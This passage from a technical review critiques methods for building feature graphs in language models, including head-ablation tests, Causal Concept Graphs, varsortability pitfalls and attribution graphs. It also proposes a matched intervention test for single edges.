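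| Model and inputs | Heads removed | Change in loss | Change in loss for random sets, mean ± standard deviation | Change in correct token's logit | Xu's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 | −1.57 | pass |
| Pythia, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 | −0.64 | weak pass |
| OLMo, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 | −4.88 | pass |
| Pythia, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 | −3.00 | pass |
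| OLMoE, natural, one routing group | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 | −1.52 | fail |

The clearest result comes from OLMo on natural text, where removing ten heads cut accuracy from 27.8 to 10.4 percent, while each random removal slightly improved the loss. The synthetic tests are less convincing because the models could barely do the task. OLMo continued the pattern correctly on only 1 percent of inputs before Xu removed any heads. Pythia's weak pass involved 25 heads with mixed functions, spread over seven layers.

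On natural text, the ordinary Ising fit for OLMoE found no communities that matched the heads' known functions. Xu then sorted the inputs into four groups by which experts the model used, and fitted an Ising model to each. In one group of 637 inputs, the communities scored 0.191 for agreement with the known functions, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Across ten random divisions of the inputs, the best group's score averaged 0.085, and the result from routing was 3.05 standard deviations above that mean. But removing the chosen community lowered the loss, by 0.65 in that group and by 1.25 on the other inputs. The experiment therefore showed that routing was related to the couplings, but not that the model needed those heads.

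Xu recommends the correct token's logit as the main measure, but it can fall without affecting the predictions, because adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability. The loss equals the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all logits, minus the correct token's logit. For Pythia on natural text, the correct logit fell by 3.00 and the loss rose by only 0.05, so the logarithm term fell by 2.95 and cancelled almost all of the drop. Xu attributes the small change in loss to later layers that rebuild what the heads supplied, but a general fall in the logits would produce the same numbers. Pythia's accuracy fell from 27.9 to 21.1 percent, which is better evidence of damage. For OLMoE, the correct logit fell by 1.52, which counts as damage under Xu's criteria, although the paper lists it as an effect in the wrong direction. The improved loss and nearly unchanged accuracy still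 support the verdict of failure.

With only five controls, a rank-based test cannot give a $p$-value below 1/6, even when a community does more damage than all five. OLMo's synthetic result was 1.83 standard deviations above the control mean on loss, which corresponds to a $p$-value of about 0.09 if the control effects are normally distributed. The natural-text controls also came from all the layers, while the tested heads were in the first two layers of OLMo and the first four of Pythia, so part of the difference may be between early and late heads.

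Xu also used labels of the heads' known functions to choose the number of communities, and combined those labels with community size and isolation to choose which community to remove. The successful tests therefore show that co-activation and labels together can find important groups, which is a weaker result than finding them without supervision. Communities from synthetic inputs overlapped little with those from natural inputs, so the choice of text also matters.

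None of these tests examines an individual edge. Removing ten heads together gives the same loss whichever of their 45 pairs the graph joins. The results also don't show that accounting for other heads, as the Ising couplings do, helped. In the dense models, a plain measure of pairwise dependence matched the labels about twice as well as the Ising couplings did.

Xu then applied the removal test to checkpoints saved during training. After two billion tokens, some OLMo heads that later specialised in the first token had almost no preference for it, but removing them already reduced accuracy by 6.1 control standard deviations more than removing random sets did. After one billion tokens, Pythia's previous-token heads had a strong attention pattern, but removing them improved the loss. So a recognisable pattern of activity can appear before or after the function it suggests.

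### Causal Concept Graphs

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, draw arrows between features. They trained TopK SAEs with 256 features on layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, using one averaged activation vector per prompt. For each of three sets of reasoning questions, they took 300 examples, kept the 64 features that were active most often, and fitted a matrix $W$ by minimising

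$$\|C-CW\|_F^2+\lambda_1\|W\|_1+\lambda_2\big(\operatorname{tr}(e^{W\circ W})-64\big)$$

The table $C$ has one row per example, and $W_{ij}$ is the weight of the arrow from feature $i$ to feature $j$. The symbol $\circ$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of matrices. The last term is zero only if the arrows form no cycles. The fitted graphs had 226 to 260 of the 4,032 possible arrows.

All 64 features are in the same layer, where activations do not feed into one another, even across tokens. None of these arrows can therefore represent a direct influence in the network.

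The evidence for the arrows is a "causal fidelity score". For feature $i$, let $D_i$ be the features that it points to with a weight above 0.01. The score starts from the average change in the predictions for these features when $c_i$, the column for feature $i$, becomes zero:

$$\Delta_i=\frac1{|D_i|}\sum_{j\in D_i}\Big\|(CW)_{\cdot j}\big|_{c_i=0}-(CW)_{\cdot j}\Big\|_1$$

The prediction for feature $j$ is the sum $\sum_k c_kW_{kj}$, so removing feature $i$ subtracts exactly $c_iW_{ij}$. Therefore

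$$\Delta_i=\|c_i\|_1\cdot\frac1{|D_i|}\sum_{j\in D_i}W_{ij}$$

The score is the feature's total activation multiplied by its average outgoing weight. The calculation does not involve GPT-2. The intervention takes place inside the fitted linear model, where a false arrow has as much effect as a true one of the same weight. The score therefore cannot confirm that any arrow is true.

The final score compares 20 features that have many outgoing arrows with 20 random ones, and averages the ratios of their effects. The denominator is set to at least 0.001, and each ratio is capped at 10. A random feature with no outgoing arrows has an effect of zero, so the ratio is usually 10. If this happens in 40 percent of the comparisons, they alone add 4 to the score. The reported average was 5.65, against 3.38 for features chosen by variance and 2.48 for those chosen by magnitude. Meherab and colleagues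 acknowledge that many ratios reach the cap for this reason and suggest using only random features that have outgoing arrows. They call their score a lower bound, but it depends heavily on how unevenly the arrows are distributed. The random baseline is also puzzling, because it is 1.032 ± 0.034 for all three datasets even though the formula depends on each dataset's graph.

### Why data rarely reveal direction

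It is generally difficult to infer the direction of arrows from observational data. The chains A→B→C and A←B←C and the common cause A←B→C all imply that A and C are independent given B. Data that satisfy only this independence cannot distinguish the three graphs. Only the collider A→B←C differs, because A and C are independent until the analyst conditions on B. Without stronger assumptions, an analyst can narrow the graph down only to a class of graphs that imply the same independences.

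Some assumptions make an edge's direction identifiable. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) lists linear effects with non-Gaussian noise, strictly non-linear effects, and linear effects with Gaussian noise whose variances are equal or known. The linear non-Gaussian result also assumes no hidden common causes, but feature tables almost always have them.

Reisach and colleagues show that methods based on squared error can instead pick up the units of measurement. Let A have variance 1, and let B equal $0.5A$ plus noise with variance 1. A graph's total squared error is the variance of the first variable plus what remains of the second after prediction:

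| Scale of A | Error for A→B | Error for B→A | Chosen arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1.25 + 0.8 = 2.05 | A→B |
| doubled | 4 + 1 = 5 | 1.25 + 3.2 = 4.45 | B→A |

Doubling A reverses the arrow without changing the process. With two variables, this criterion always draws the arrow from the variable with the smaller variance to the one with the larger.

This rule did well in common simulations because variance tends to accumulate along causal paths. To measure the effect, Reisach and colleagues define *varsortability* as the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. Varsortability averaged more than 0.94 in their linear simulations. A simple baseline that sorted variables by variance and then ran sparse regressions matched leading algorithms. When all variables had the same variance, those algorithms recovered neither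 the true graph nor its class of equivalent graphs.

The first term in the Causal Concept Graphs objective is a squared error of this type, and the paper doesn't describe rescaling the codes. The variance of an SAE feature depends on how often and how strongly it fires. For on/off features that fire on 5 and 25 percent of examples, the variances are 0.05 and 0.19, so the method would tend to draw an arrow from the rarer feature to the more common one. Where a narrow concept implies a broad one, that arrow would look sensible even though it came from the difference in variance.

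The direction of edges between layers is already known, so an analyst can regress each later feature on the earlier ones. Hidden causes can still create false edges.

### A test for a single edge

Take an edge from a source feature in one layer to a target feature in a later layer. The test uses text that played no part in estimating the graph:

1. Find tokens on which the source fires, run the model, and record the target's raw value. The thresholded code would hide changes below the threshold.
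2. Set the source to zero by subtracting its contribution from the activation vector. Leave the reconstruction error in place and run the later layers again.
3. Record the change in the target, which is the source's *total effect*.
4. Repeat the run while holding the features in between at their original values. The remaining change is the *direct effect*.
5. Do the same for matched pairs that the graph does not join.

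Holding mediators (the features between the source and the target) fixed matters because a conditional-dependence graph should omit indirect links. Suppose each unit of the source raises the target by 0.3 directly and raises a mediator by 0.8, and each unit of the mediator raises the target by 0.5. The total effect is $0.3+0.8\times0.5=0.7$ per unit of the source, but only 0.3 with the mediator held fixed. To isolate the indirect effect, the analyst can leave the source alone and patch in the mediator's value from a run without the source, which lowers the target by 0.4 per unit of the source removed in that run. In a non-linear network, the direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total.

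The type of dictionary determines which mediators an analyst can hold fixed. Most SAEs describe the *residual stream*, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. Anything that passes from layer 5 to layer 12 is also in the vector at layer 8, often as a near-copy of the source feature. Holding every layer-8 feature fixed would therefore also block the direct path, except for what passes through the reconstruction error. Transcoders avoid this problem because their features describe what a layer adds, so the analyst can hold those additions fixed while the source's original contribution continues past them.

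Each joined pair should be compared with an unjoined pair from the same layers that has similar firing rates, source strength and raw correlation. Without matched correlations, joined pairs could do better merely because features that fire together are more often related, which a co-activation graph would already reveal. If joined pairs have larger direct effects than unjoined pairs with equal correlation, accounting for the other features has added information beyond correlation. With 200 independent comparisons, the joined pair would need to have the larger effect about 56 percent of the time to pass a one-sided test at the 5 percent level.

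Some tests of single features and groups already use well-matched controls. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, removed features whose directions pointed to a coherent set of output tokens. They paired each one with a control feature of the same norm that was active in the same layer and position. Removing the selected feature changed its associated token's logit more than removing the control did in 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. For groups, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses random sets with as many features in each layer as the tested group, which would have avoided the layer mismatch in Xu's natural-text tests.

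These experiments measure effects on the model's output, and a feature can have a large effect on the output regardless of which features the graph connects it to. The same limitation applies to the interventions by Shen and colleagues, who added and removed the leading features for 26 concepts. For 20 of those concepts, an ordinary SAE needed two features to exceed the effect of one feature from their adaptive graph SAE. This is evidence that the graph SAE learns better features, but it doesn't show that the graph's edges are correct. Balcells and colleagues came closer to testing edges when they removed features in GPT-2 small, but those edges represented co-activation. Nobody appears to have run the matched test on conditional-dependence edges between SAE features.

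The computation required is manageable. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, note that intervening on every edge separately scales poorly, and describe a gradient approximation called edge attribution patching. One run with a source removed measures its total effect on every later feature, so testing 2,000 sources on 100 tokens each takes 200,000 altered runs, regardless of the number of edges. Gradients can narrow the list of candidates first, but they are reliable only for moderate changes. When Guo and colleagues pushed features to five times their maximum observed activation, the actual effect differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half for most features.

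The result also depends on the sample and the type of intervention. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) finds that causal estimates, and the circuits researchers build from them, change substantially with resampling and choice of method. Setting a feature to zero can put the network in a state it never reaches on real text, so it is useful to repeat the test by replacing the feature's value with one from another token. An edge that holds up under both interventions, with an interval calculated over documents, is much better supported than one with a large effect on a few prompts.

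An edge between two features in the same layer needs a different experiment, because neither feature can influence the other. The researcher can remove earlier features and look for one whose removal changes both. Such a feature would be a common cause inside the network and would explain the edge. If the researcher finds none, the edge could still come from the text, several small causes, or the SAE itself.

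### Edges read from the computation

Attribution graphs take their edges from the model's weights instead of from co-occurrence. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to all later ones. For one prompt, with attention patterns held fixed, a feature's raw value is the sum of its incoming edges.

These attribution graphs were checked by removing each feature in turn on 20 prompts and measuring the effect on downstream features. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. The check mainly tests the indirect paths included in that influence. Direct edges are "nearly forced to be confirmed" when attention stays fixed, because the intervention uses the same linear weights that defined them. A broader check made the same change in the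 model and in its transcoder replacement, then compared the effects. These had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later but agreed considerably less over further layers, so attribution edges are more trustworthy across fewer layers.

Fixing the attention patterns also hides part of the computation. When a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" token. It doesn't show that the model attended to that token because "Aunt" came just before it. A feature that influences a target by directing attention can therefore have no edge to that target.

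The reconstruction error appears as extra nodes that have outgoing edges but are themselves unexplained. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, reaches about 0.7 to 0.8 explained variance on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, which leaves about 20 to 30% of the variance unexplained. Researchers can test particular graphs with *circuit-tracer*, an open tool that computes the edges and sets features to chosen values in the model.

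Unlike attribution edges, the direct weights $V_{ij}$ between transcoder features apply to every prompt, but many of them join features that never fire together. Ameisen and colleagues reduce this interference by including the activations $a_i$ and $a_j$ of the source and target:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{adjusted}}=\frac{\mathbb E[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb E[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

This adjustment brings back some of the problems of co-activation. It turned many tiny weights into strong edges, which could happen when two features merely share a topic. And if one feature completely suppresses another, the two never fire together, so the adjusted weight is zero however strong the suppression. A dependence graph estimated from enough text could flag such exclusions, and an intervention could then test them.

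Another approach trains the transcoders to have few connections. A learned mask $M$ of zeros and ones multiplies the weights $V$ entry by entry, giving $M_{ij}V_{ij}$, and a penalty limits the number of ones. Two features are then connected either on every prompt or on none, and the connections that remain can be negative. The masked model still takes its attention patterns from the original model. An early version for the six-layer model Pythia-70M had many features that never fired, and its errors accumulated from layer to layer. Feature splitting also adds connections, because a later feature that depends on "animal" may have to use separate features for elephants, lizards and cats.

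| Method | Where its edges come from | What a correct edge means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional-dependence graph | codes from a corpus | two features are related given the others | no evidence of influence |
| Edge-level intervention | altered runs of the model | changing the source changes the target | results depend on the prompts and the kind of change |
| Attribution graph | weights and activations on one prompt | the source contributes directly to the target | fixed attention and reconstruction error |
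| Sparsely connected transcoder | weights that remain after masking | the replacement uses the source to compute the target | the replacement may compute the target differently from the model |

As with the lasso, the number of connections depends on the penalty, and a stronger penalty also worsens the reconstruction. We can test whether the remaining connections are real by removing their sources in the original model. Removing sources that the mask disconnected can also reveal connections that the penalty left out.
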